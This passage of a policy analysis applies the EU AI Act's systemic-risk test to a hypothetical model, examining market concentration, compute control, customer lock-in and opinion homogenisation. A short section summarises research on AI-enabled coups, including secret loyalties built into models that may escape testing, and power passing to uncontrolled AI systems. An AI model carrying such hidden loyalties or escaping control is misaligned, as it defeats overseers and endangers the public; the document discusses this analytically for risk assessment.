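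They also distinguish four levels at which systemic risk can arise: one widely adopted model, several models that fail in similar ways, a model built into a large platform, and a model built into an institution such as a court or bank. Assessing one model at a time can miss risks that arise across several. If five leading models all lean the same way on rent control, each provider may find that its own model has a small effect, even though the combined effect is large.

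Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) took a broader approach in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They searched three academic databases for work linking AI with terms such as "systemic risk" and "societal harm", and found 1,781 documents. Removing duplicates left 1,452, which three researchers screened independently. The team kept 86 and derived from them 13 categories and 50 sources of risk.

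"Power" is a category of its own, covering concentrated military, economic or political power. Homogenisation has no separate category and falls partly under "information", which includes large-scale influence on how people come to know things, and partly under "irreversible change", which includes cultural norms. Adaptation lag is split between "economy" and "governance", and "rapid development outpacing regulation" is listed among the sources of risk.

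The taxonomy is good evidence that academics discuss these risks, and a signatory can use it when compiling its list, but it does not show that the risks meet the definition in Article 3(65). Uuk and colleagues adopt that definition but take it to mean large-scale societal risks in general, and they do not test each category for specificity. They state that they did not judge whether the risks were plausible, and this first version rests on a rapid review of the 86 documents. They also consulted Maham and Küspert's report when choosing their search terms, so the overlap between the two lists is not entirely independent confirmation. They observe that these risks tend to be cumulative, more like climate change than a sudden accident, which matters for any assessment.

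*Collective Societal Risks* (2026), a report by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), develops the same idea, arguing that EU law focuses on identifiable individual harm and so misses effects that arise when lawful products influence millions of people slightly and repeatedly. It divides these effects into informational risks (what people see), cognitive risks (how they interpret it) and behavioural risks (what they choose to do). Recommender systems can fragment audiences by showing people different things, whereas language models, according to the report, give everyone broadly similar answers and so risk making contested knowledge look settled. That risk is close to homogenisation, although the contrast with recommender systems weakens when chatbots remember individual users.

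Kommerskollegium's claim that the law has a blind spot is too strong for models in the systemic-risk class. The report examines the Act's bans on manipulation and its transparency rules, but it covers the duties for general-purpose models only in a footnote and does not assess whether the risks it describes fall under "society as a whole" in Article 3(65). Some of its strongest evidence also comes from social media, including an experiment on political participation among 61 million Facebook users. Its point about enforcement is better founded, because a cumulative effect may have no identifiable victim or single cause.

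### Applying the test to the example model

The table applies the middle reading of "specific" and notes where another element is open to dispute.

| Element | Concentration of power | Ideological homogenisation | Adaptation lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harm | Met: customers may face higher prices or worse terms, and public bodies may become dependent | Uncertain: convergence is harmful only if something valuable disappears from debate | Met: people may lose income before help arrives |
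| Specific to high-impact capabilities | Arguable: a clearly better model is harder to replace, but this one is barely over the compute threshold | Weak: a less advanced model can have the same leaning | Arguable: better models can take over more work, but less advanced ones also displace workers |
| Significant impact on the Union market | Likely: 12,000 businesses use the model | Uncertain: 40 million users give it reach, but harm to debate may count only on the broad reading of "market" | Likely if many firms change their staffing at once |
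| Propagation along the value chain | Met: new prices, terms or restrictions reach every dependent firm | Met: the leaning passes into products unless firms override it | Partly met: job losses can spread through products, but the delay arises in schools, agencies and legislatures |
| Result | Identify and analyse | Borderline; include provisionally | Too broad as a whole; identify a narrower risk, such as rapid job losses in one occupation |

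Two competent assessors could disagree about these results without either misreading the law. The deepest disagreement would be over what to hold constant when comparing models. Suppose a less capable version of the example model would have attracted 10 million users instead of 40 million, and that both versions influence each user equally. One assessor compares the effect per user, finds no difference and concludes that homogenisation is not specific to high-impact capabilities. The other compares the total effect, finds that the more capable model influences four times as many people and concludes that homogenisation is specific to those capabilities.

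The first assessor's reading fits the text better. Article 3(65) mentions reach under market impact, and if reach could also establish specificity, the specificity requirement would exclude very little. The second assessor can reply that Recital 110 mentions capabilities and reach together, and that people choose a model largely for what it can do. Evidence that more capable models change people's minds more in each conversation, or that people leave more decisions to them, would satisfy both assessors.

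The assessors might also disagree about how much one model contributes. If the provider withdrew the example model, its customers would probably move to a similar one, and opinions and jobs might change just as much. The first assessor concludes that the model adds almost no risk. The second objects that every provider could make the same argument, so nobody would assess an effect that all of them cause together. The Code refers to risks "stemming from the model", which favours the first view. Articles 3(65) and 55 refer to models in the plural, which gives the second some support, though the plural often has little significance in legislation.

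A third disagreement could arise because the example model is probably not among the most advanced in late 2026. An assessor might argue that no risk can be specific to capabilities the model lacks. That argument concerns the model's classification, and the presumption still applies until the Commission accepts the argument.

Under the Code, signatories are to resolve doubts about Appendix 1 in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm and the legal definition of systemic risk. Including a borderline risk provisionally is usually sounder than excluding it, because exclusion ends the process before the provider has done most of the work that could show whether the risk is real.

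### What the analysis must contain

A provider analyses each identified risk in five parts, set out in Measures 3.1 to 3.5. The parts may overlap, and the provider may have to return to earlier ones as it learns more.

Measure 3.1 covers information not tied to a particular model. Literature reviews, market analyses, forecasts, expert interviews and public surveys are acceptable methods. For concentration of power, a market analysis could show how many alternatives customers have. For homogenisation, surveys conducted before the model's release could provide a baseline that the provider cannot recreate later.

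Measure 3.2 requires the provider to evaluate the model itself, using methods that are at least state of the art. The evaluation may examine the model's effects as well as its capabilities and propensities, so the provider can use simulations and studies with human participants, not only question sets. It must also include open-ended testing, which could reveal that the model leans one way on a subject nobody had thought to test.

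Measure 3.3 requires risk modelling, which means starting from the scenarios and setting out the pathways by which the harm could occur. In the rent-control scenario, the provider would have to connect the model's answers to what users read, then to what they believe, and then to the spread of opinion in the population. Evidence that the answers affect what users read does little to show that changes in users' beliefs affect the spread of opinion.

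Under Measure 3.4, the provider estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate may be a number, a range or a qualitative rating such as "moderate", so the provider cannot omit it for lack of precise data.

Measure 3.5 requires monitoring after release. The provider could collect user feedback, talk regularly to affected groups, analyse usage in ways that protect privacy, or support independent research. If it runs its own chatbot on the model, it must monitor the model there too. In most cases it must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safety mitigations for the risk in question. To assess homogenisation, the evaluators would also need the ordinary version, because 40 million people read its answers.

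## Assessing concentration of power

In the concentration scenario for the example model, the provider raises its prices by half and a third of its 12,000 business users cannot switch within a year. To estimate how likely that is, an assessor has to know what could prevent customers from switching, and then find out whether it applies to this provider. Concentration could also allow a supplier to withhold something that nobody else can provide, or allow a few people to make decisions that used to need the cooperation of many.

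### Why large providers tend to grow larger

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, build their analysis of the market on the gap between the high cost of training and the low cost of answering one more request. The average cost of serving a customer is:

average cost = running cost per unit + fixed cost ÷ units sold

With a fixed cost of 1 billion euros and a running cost of 1 euro per unit, a firm that sells 1 billion units has an average cost of 2 euros, and a firm that sells 100 million has an average cost of 11 euros. The larger firm could make a profit of 3 billion euros by charging 5 euros per unit, far less than its smaller rival needs to charge to break even. One model can also edit text, check code and plan holidays, so the same fixed cost covers many industries.

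The same costs can also lead to intense price competition. Once a firm has trained its model, it gains from any sale above 1 euro. Two equally good firms will therefore undercut each other until the price is close to 1 euro, and neither will recover the billion it spent on training. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and Korinek and Vipra thought the market was close to it in September 2024. They did not find this reassuring, because digital platforms had gone through a similar phase in which most competitors gave up after years of losses and the survivors went on to earn monopoly profits.

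Whether that happens here depends on how many firms the market can support. Suppose all providers together earn 10 billion euros a year after running costs, and each must spend 1 billion a year to keep up. At most ten firms can break even. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that collects data on AI, estimates that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. If the required spending rises at that rate while earnings double, the market can support five firms a year later. If both grow at the same rate, it can still support ten.

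Korinek and Vipra could not tell which would grow faster. At least one leading company's revenue has since grown very quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. But a newcomer has to pay its training costs without an incumbent's revenue.

Other forces that helped platforms dominate are weaker for models. A ChatGPT user gains little when others join, whereas a social network is useless without other people. Data from users can improve a model, but Korinek and Vipra do not consider it the main source of quality. They cite work showing that a lagging firm can benefit more than the leader from extra data if returns diminish quickly enough. Users' inertia, however, matters as much as it did for platforms.

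Their best evidence that newcomers could still enter the market was xAI, Elon Musk's company, which had a model among the top three within 17 months of its founding. By May 2026 xAI had agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre and part of a second site to Anthropic, a direct rival, for up to $15 billion a year. xAI was expanding the second site at the same time, so it had not stopped competing. Still, entering the market has become much more expensive. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion.

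### Control of chips and cloud computing

A model provider that faces strong competition can still depend on a supplier with no competitors. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces this dependence from models through cloud computing, chips and chipmaking equipment to minerals. ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC does about 90% of the advanced packaging that joins processors to memory. One firm sells about 86% of AI accelerators, the chips used to train and run models.

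Suppliers in such a position can raise prices or cut off supply, and which of these matters depends on the input's share of the buyer's costs. A price rise increases the buyer's costs roughly in proportion to that share. Epoch AI estimates that servers account for 60% of the lifetime cost of a large AI data centre, so a 10% rise in server prices adds about 6% to that cost. Gallium, a metal used in chips, accounts for almost none of a chip's cost, so tripling its price would hardly affect chip buyers, but a halt in supply would. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium. It put the metal under export licensing in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

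Most model providers rent their computing power from cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. In 2024, Korinek and Vipra worried that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, could use that position to stifle OpenAI once Microsoft had good models of its own. OpenAI has since signed cloud deals with Google and Amazon as well, which makes the threat much weaker. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and others.

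Nvidia also depends on its largest customers. Four or five of them account for about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI's figures, so losing one would hurt its business. Google depends on Nvidia least. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google holds about a quarter of the AI computing power sold since 2022, and that about three quarters of Google's share comes from chips it designed itself.

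### Control over the firms downstream

A downstream firm writes its prompts to suit a model's behaviour, tests the results and perhaps fine-tunes the model, which makes switching providers harder. The provider can then raise prices, restrict what the firm may do, launch a competing product or favour one of the firm's rivals.

An AI provider can favour some customers over their rivals without any hostility towards those rivals. OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4, and Korinek and Vipra point out that this put the three companies ahead of their competitors. A few months' head start would matter little for a language app, but it could matter a lot if the model does most of a firm's work. Korinek and Vipra suggest that models may become like electricity, which a business can barely compete without, and that rules may then be needed to stop providers discriminating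 between customers.

Sweden's Kommerskollegium describes influence over consumers as another source of market power. An assistant that chooses which products people see can shape demand, and firms can use AI to tailor prices and offers to each buyer's behaviour. A provider could therefore gain power over sellers without charging them anything. Its report presents this as a plausible mechanism and does not try to measure it.

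### From wages to the owners of models

If AI does work that people used to do, income shifts away from wages, but not necessarily to the model's provider. Who receives it depends largely on how much competition there is among providers and among the firms that use their models. Suppose a firm has sales of 100 and spends 60 on wages. It replaces half of its staff with an AI service that costs the provider 10 to run. The firm's wage bill falls by 30, which leaves 20 after the cost of running the service. If several providers compete, they will charge little more than 10, and the 20 will go to the firm's owners or, if the firm also has competitors, to its customers. If there is only one provider, it can charge almost 30 and keep nearly all of the 20.

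*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) provides a possible defence of concentration. It argues that concentrated AI markets make larger profits, which a government could tax to spread the gains. In its benchmark model, market power is 1 for a monopoly and 1/*m* for *m* equal competitors. Going from one firm to four lowers market power from 1 to 0.25, while going from ten to twenty-five lowers it only from 0.1 to 0.04. The paper does not say that concentration is better for people. A government would also have to be able and willing to tax the companies, which is least certain when they are very powerful.

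*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose political influence as AI replaces their labour, even if no one intends this. Labour has received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and the paper argues that governments and markets serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and consumers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion in favour of more automation, which would make them wealthier still.

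Each step is plausible, but the argument is about incentives and contains little about their size. A state that no longer needs its citizens' labour may still hold elections, and voters whose wages are falling have good reason to vote for redistribution. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that the same technology gives governments new means to influence voters. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects to a different step, the assumption in such scenarios that AI progress continues without interruption. That assumption has held so far, but the argument works only if it holds until AI can replace people across most of the economy.

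Part of the scenario also falls outside concentration of power. Kulveit and colleagues consider the possibility that power might pass to AI systems that nobody effectively controls. No company, person or state would then hold that power, so this outcome would be better assessed under the Code's category of loss of control.

### A lead that feeds itself

Model providers use their own models to write code and do research. A provider with a better internal model than its competitors can develop its next model faster, which Korinek and Vipra call an intelligence feedback loop.

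Suppose the leading developer's model makes its research 50% faster, and a rival's model makes the rival's research 20% faster. In a year, the leader does work that would previously have taken 18 months and the rival does work that would have taken 14.4, so the lead grows by 3.6 months. It keeps growing as long as the speed-ups stay unequal and further progress does not become too much harder. But if the leader sells access to its best model, the rival can use it too, and the difference between their speed-ups shrinks.

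For this pathway, the useful measurement is the capability gap between the model a provider uses internally and the one it lets others use. The provider can measure this gap by running the same research tasks on both models. Outsiders usually cannot measure it, and market shares do not indicate its size.

### Using AI to take political power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines deliberate seizures of power. A would-be autocrat has always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. AI systems able to do their work would remove that check. The report identifies three dangers: institutions staffed by AI loyal to their leader, secret loyalties built into a system during development, and a small group with exclusive access to the most capable models.

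Secret loyalty is in one respect the easiest of these pathways for a provider to examine, even though it sounds the most remote. It would be a property of the model, whereas market share depends on competitors. Evaluators can test whether a model treats requests from its provider's executives differently, and auditors can check who can alter its training without a second person's approval. Finding nothing would be weak evidence that the model has no such loyalty, since a well-hidden one may appear only in circumstances that nobody tested.

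Korinek and Vipra link the political pathway to the economic ones. If one company controlled AI that could do any cognitive work, its market would be the whole economy, and ordinary competition policy would also serve as a check on political power. Most assessments will deal with much smaller cases, such as a ministry that can no longer process benefit claims without one provider's model.

### Measuring a market

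The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares in per cent. For four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%:

HHI = 40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

The index's maximum is 10,000, for a monopoly. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would be just as concentrated, here about 3.3. If the two smallest firms merge, their shares of 20% and 10% become a single share of 30%, and the index rises to 1,600 + 900 + 900 = 3,400. A merger always adds twice the product of the two shares, in this case 2 × 20 × 10 = 400.

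US competition authorities treat a market with a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The AI Act has no such threshold, so the number is only a point of comparison.

The result depends heavily on what counts as the market. If 100 legal-advice apps each have 1% of users, the app market has an HHI of 100. But if 60 of those apps run on one model, 30 on a second and 10 on a third, the market for the underlying models has an HHI of 4,600. A lawyer can choose among 100 apps, but the provider of the most popular model could still disrupt 60 of them with one update.

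Real figures vary just as widely. The indices below come from Akimitsu or, where marked, from a calculation on his shares.

| Market, mid-2026 | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Model use on OpenRouter, by provider | 19% | about 1,150 |
| Model use on OpenRouter, by country of developer | 66% (China) | about 5,450 (calculated) |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | about 57% | 4,174 |
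| AI accelerators | 86% | at least 7,400 (calculated) |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% | 8,100 |
| Machines for printing the most advanced chips | 100% | 10,000 |

Akimitsu concludes that public debate focuses on the least concentrated layer. He is right about the chips, but his evidence on models is weak. One index uses data from OpenRouter, a service through which developers can reach many companies' models, so its customers have already made switching easy for themselves. The data exclude people who open ChatGPT directly and firms that buy straight from a provider. Akimitsu calls the figure a proxy and a snapshot of one platform. His other index for the model layer, about 490 for 2025, counts models released, so an unused model weighs as much as one with a billion users.

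An assessor also has to decide which firms to count as a single supplier. At the end of 2023, by the estimate Korinek and Vipra cite, OpenAI had 39% of spending on generative AI, Microsoft 30% and Google 7%. Those three shares alone give an HHI of 2,470. But Microsoft was selling OpenAI's models, and counting the two firms as one supplier raises the HHI to 4,810. The shares are far too old to describe the present market, but the same choice arises whenever a cloud company resells another company's model.

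### Compute, revenue and usage

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has the best recent figures on computing power. It estimates how much five leading developers were using in December 2025, measured in equivalents of one Nvidia H100 chip. The last two columns are calculated from its central estimates, taking the world total as 16 million chips, the reference figure in Epoch AI's earlier analysis.

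| Developer | Central estimate | 90% range | Share of the five | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% | 4% |

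Among the five, the HHI is about 2,220. If the market is all working AI chips, the five contribute only about 325 points, and the total depends on how the remaining 62% is divided. The narrower market is better for assessing who can train a leading model, and the wider one for assessing who could run an existing open-weight model, since almost any of those chips could run one.

AI computing power is shifting towards the leading companies. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15–20% of the world's total at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they quadrupled their computing power every year while the world total tripled, a share of 20% would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. It offers this as an illustration and thinks growth may well slow before then, because chip production could not keep up. The latest spending figures show no slowdown yet. Anthropic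 spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

Revenue is harder to compare because the companies count it differently. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic books the full price when a cloud partner sells its models, while OpenAI, before 2026, booked 20%. If each company made $100 of sales directly and $100 through partners, Anthropic would report $200 and OpenAI $120. Anthropic would then seem to have 62.5% of a market that the two shared equally.

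The difference in how companies count partner sales still causes confusion. Fortune, in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026), put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November. A widely reported figure from September had been $70 billion. According to Axios, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026), someone had adjusted the September figure upwards to count partner sales in full, as Anthropic does. Anthropic's own annualised revenue was reportedly approaching $45 billion in May. Calculating either company's share of their combined revenue from these figures would give a precise-looking number with no clear meaning, because the figures differ in date and method.

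The OpenRouter shares from July 2026 are the most recent usage figures in the table above. None of these figures covers the EU separately, although the relevant impact under the Act is on the Union market. The provider of the example model at least knows who its European customers are, and that information is more relevant to the harm in the scenario than a worldwide index.

### Whether customers can leave

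A provider could test whether its customers are able to leave by running a sample of their real tasks on two competing models. It would record how many of the results meet the customer's standard, and how much work and time switching takes. This test is needed in addition to market share, which only shows how many customers the provider has.

Suppose a typical business pays the provider of the example model 50,000 euros a year, and switching to another model would cost it 30,000 euros once. If the provider raises its price by 50%, staying costs an extra 25,000 euros a year. Switching then pays for itself in a little over 14 months, so the business will switch if it plans two years ahead but not if it plans only one.

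If a third of the 12,000 businesses could not leave, the extra cost would be 4,000 × €25,000, or €100 million a year. If the tests show that only 600 could not leave, mostly makers of certified products who would have to repeat their certification, the cost would fall to €15 million a year. But cost is a poor measure of severity if 40 of those 600 are hospitals, so the provider should report who the captive customers are as well as how many there are.

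In late 2026 the example model would have many substitutes, since its training compute is barely above the legal threshold. Customers would be locked in mainly by the work they have put into adapting to it. That weakens the case that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, though the effect on customers is the same whatever the cause.

### Does cheap access disperse power?

The strongest evidence against lasting concentration is the fall in prices. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science with OpenAI's o3 model cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score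 for 0.04 cents per question.

The price of a fixed level of capability falls fastest at first, by 66% a quarter, and slows to a 32% quarterly fall after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability, before competition and better technology remove it. This is roughly what one would expect if no company can keep a monopoly on a given level of capability. They caution that benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs. One reader, Nils Lehr, replied that investors are covering the companies' losses, so subsidies may explain part of the fall. If he is right, low prices are compatible with Korinek and Vipra's account of tipping, in which firms lose money for years in the hope of dominating later.

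Open-weight models are also close behind the leading closed models. Since January 2026 they have trailed by about four months, by the measure in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Models that run on a single consumer graphics chip trail by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. The gap may not stay small, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that it briefly closed in 2024 and reopened in 2025.

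The leading models are also close substitutes in conversation. Stanford HAI gives their scores on Arena, where people compare two answers and choose the better one, as of March 2026. Anthropic had 1,503, OpenAI 1,481 and DeepSeek, which releases open-weight models, 1,424. For two models whose scores differ by Δ, the chance that people prefer the higher-rated one is:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

Anthropic's model would beat OpenAI's about 53% of the time and DeepSeek's about 61% of the time, so a customer who only wants a good answer loses little by switching. A customer who relies on a model for a week's work may lose more, but this test does not measure that loss.

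There is less evidence on how often customers actually switch. Market shares on OpenRouter are fragmented, which is consistent with frequent switching, but its users are the people most likely to switch. Anthropic's growth in early 2026 shows that spending on one provider can rise sharply within a few months, but much of that was probably new spending rather than spending moved from competitors.

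Low prices alone do not determine who has power. If a provider withdraws API access to its model, a firm loses the model however little it was paying. A firm that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it on chips rented from any of several cloud companies. A price cut on an API therefore mainly spreads use, while releasing the parameters also disperses control over that model. But a release gives users no say in the design of the next model, and the chips still come from the same few suppliers.

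Concentration also depends on relative power. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to, because the leaders' own models are also becoming cheaper to run at any given level of capability. Although a given level of capability is getting cheaper, *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running frontier models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year.

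If a task cost 1 euro last year, a firm with 1,000 euros could pay for 1,000 of them. If the price has since fallen 13-fold, it can now pay for 13,000. If the cost of using the best available model has risen tenfold, the same money buys 100 tasks from that model. The 13,000 cheaper tasks are plainly the better bargain for translating contracts, and cheap access has made the firm less dependent. But they may not be good enough for defending a network against an attacker who uses the best model, or for making a discovery before a richer competitor does.

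Cheap access therefore disperses power where a fixed level of capability is enough, and much more so if the model is open-weight. It does far less where success depends on having a better model than someone else. Most of the 12,000 businesses in the example probably need only a fixed level of capability. The pathways through research and political power mostly depend on having the better model, so a falling price per token is weak evidence against them.

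### Who controls a company, and who controls a release

Market data also don't show who makes the decisions inside a provider. When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it set out a structure that gives public shareholders almost no control, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026). A trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by their holding company. They can give away most of their wealth without losing that vote, but it lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days.

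Arguably, this protects the company from investors who would put profit before safety. It also removes the investors as a check on the founders, and it makes the trust's independence very important, since the trust's powers can be amended. None of this affects Anthropic's market share. The practical questions for an assessor are who can change the model specification, who can order an exception to it, and whether anyone able to refuse such a change or exception would find out about it.

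Governments can also control a model they do not own. An American executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would show the government their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at first, at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

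Such scrutiny may well be sensible, and it limits the power of the companies, but it also concentrates power in a government that European customers did not elect. If a European business contracts for two American models so that one can back up the other, a single order from Washington could still affect both. By Akimitsu's count of who produces frontier models, the HHI by firm has stayed near 500, while the HHI by country rose from about 3,000 in 2023 to over 5,500 in 2026. The 2026 figure is provisional because it runs only through July and rests on 23 models. An assessor can at least specify a scenario in which the model becomes unavailable for 19 days, as those two did. The provider then works out which public services and businesses could carry on.

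### Common errors

A company's valuation reflects what investors hope for, so a high valuation does not prove that the company has market power. If investors see a 10% chance that a company will one day have a monopoly worth 1 trillion euros, they may value it at 100 billion even though it cannot raise its prices today. OpenAI's valuation was far above its competitors' in early 2023, yet by September 2024 fourteen companies had models better than the original GPT-4. Revenue per employee is also a poor measure of market power, because it leaves out the enormous sums that AI companies spend on computers. In May 2026 it was about $14 million at Anthropic and $6.5 million at OpenAI, higher than at any large technology company.

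High concentration does not by itself establish market power. Akimitsu cites many economists who warn against this inference, because a firm can gain share simply by being better or cheaper. It is also a common mistake to infer from a low concentration index that firms lack market power, since a firm can still have power over customers who cannot switch to a competitor.

People also add up shares from different layers, which can count the same chips twice. Cloud companies own 71% of AI computing power and the five leading developers use a little under 40%, but these are largely the same chips. Google and Meta appear in both groups.

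Finally, an assessor may blame one model for the concentration of the whole market. Suppose the example model's provider is the firm with 10% in the four-firm market above. If it withdrew and its customers moved to the other three firms in proportion to those firms' market shares, the HHI would rise from 3,000 to about 3,580. By that measure, the provider's presence makes the market less concentrated, even though its 600 captive customers would still have no alternative.

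## Tracing how a model could make opinions more alike

Many providers can still give everyone the same answers if they train their models in similar ways, so market shares are a poor measure of ideological homogenisation. To judge how likely the rent-control scenario is, an assessor has to find out why the example model gives one-sided answers, how many people receive them and how much they change what those people think.

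### How values enter a model

A language model first learns to predict text, so its answers at that stage roughly reproduce the mix of views in its training text. If articles attacking rent control outnumber those defending it, the model will attack it more often than it defends it. That mix differs from the mix among citizens, because some people write far more than others and some languages have far more text online.

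Training on human ratings then tends to narrow the mix. Raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which one they will choose, and the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers score well with that predictor. A penalty keeps the model from moving too far from its starting point. If the model can give only answer A or answer B, the standard formula for the result is:

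new odds of A = old odds of A × (odds that a rater chooses A)^(1/β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model starts by giving A and B equally often, and raters choose A 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If β is 1, the trained model also gives A 60% of the time. If β is 0.1, the odds become 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, and the model gives A 98% of the time. The raters' majority grows in the model's answers because always giving the more popular answer earns a higher average score than giving each answer as often as raters choose it.

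Real training involves many possible answers and never reaches the exact optimum, but it pushes the model in this direction. The winning answer can be balanced. If raters prefer to see both sides of the rent control debate, the model will learn to give both sides, and everyone will get much the same survey of the arguments.

Developers also train models on written principles. Anthropic publishes a long document, which it calls a constitution, on how its model Claude should behave. According to *Claude’s new constitution*, Anthropic uses the document at various stages of training, and Claude uses it to generate synthetic training data. A single sentence about political topics in the document can therefore shape many training examples.

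Finally, a downstream provider can write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. A tenants' association could tell the example model to argue for tenants, and a landlords' association could tell it to argue for landlords. A system prompt leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so it affects only the users of that product, and everyone else still gets the model provider's default answer.

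### Who decides the default

OpenAI announced the latest revision of its model specification, the Model Spec, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* on 29 October 2026. The revision arranges the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within both. By default, the model should approach questions objectively. Users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not guess that they want one.

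Developers and users can change many defaults but not the Spec's top-level rules. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the Spec is still the only source of those rules. Mowshowitz also objects to OpenAI's decision to edit the Spec to remove whole sections telling the model to love humanity and to be curious. OpenAI retired them as style guidance, but he disagrees with that description.

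OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree with the balance the new Spec strikes, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) links the Spec to the aim of AI that more people can "understand, and help shape". But commenting on a draft gives people much less influence than voting on it would.

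At Anthropic, Amanda Askell wrote most of *Claude's Constitution* and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of it, with contributions from colleagues, people outside the company and several Claude models. On political topics, the constitution asks Claude to give balanced information, use neutral terms and make the best case for most viewpoints on request. Businesses that build on Claude can usually change this default. The constitution also asks Claude to avoid encouraging "a homogenization of views", because Claude talks to so many people at once that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. The constitution states that its own approach to ethics is not fully neutral.

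Maham and Küspert worried in 2023 that society could not debate the values built into AI models if developers kept their guidelines secret. Publishing the guidelines partly addresses that concern. Yuval Shany, a law professor, finds it unclear what sources Anthropic's more specific guidelines draw on, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. *Open problems with Claude’s Constitution* suggests that Anthropic promise to consult Askell and the latest Claude model about every change, and to say publicly when it overrides either of them, but the company would still make the final decision.

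An instruction to be balanced also requires someone to make a difficult judgement about which questions are settled. Under Anthropic's default, the model should give several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Whether a one-sided answer about rent control complies therefore depends on whether the people who train the model believe that economists have settled the question.

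### What a shared model does to opinions

A simple formula helps to separate effects that people often confuse. Put opinions on rent control on a scale from 0 (abolish it) to 100 (apply it everywhere). If a user's opinion is *x*, the model's position is *m*, and the user moves a fraction *w* of the way towards the model, then:

new opinion = (1 − w)x + wm

If two people start at 30 and 70 and *w* is 0.1 (chosen for easy arithmetic), a model at 50 moves the first to 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 50 = 32 and the second to 68. The table compares this with other cases.

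| Case | Person at 30 | Person at 70 | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before using a model | 30 | 70 | 40 | 50 |
| Both use a model at 50 | 32 | 68 | 36 | 50 |
| Both use a model at 80 | 35 | 71 | 36 | 53 |
| They use models at 20 and 80 | 29 | 71 | 42 | 50 |
| Only the person at 70 uses a model, at 80 | 30 | 71 | 41 | 50.5 |
| Each uses a model that matches their own view | 30 | 70 | 40 | 50 |

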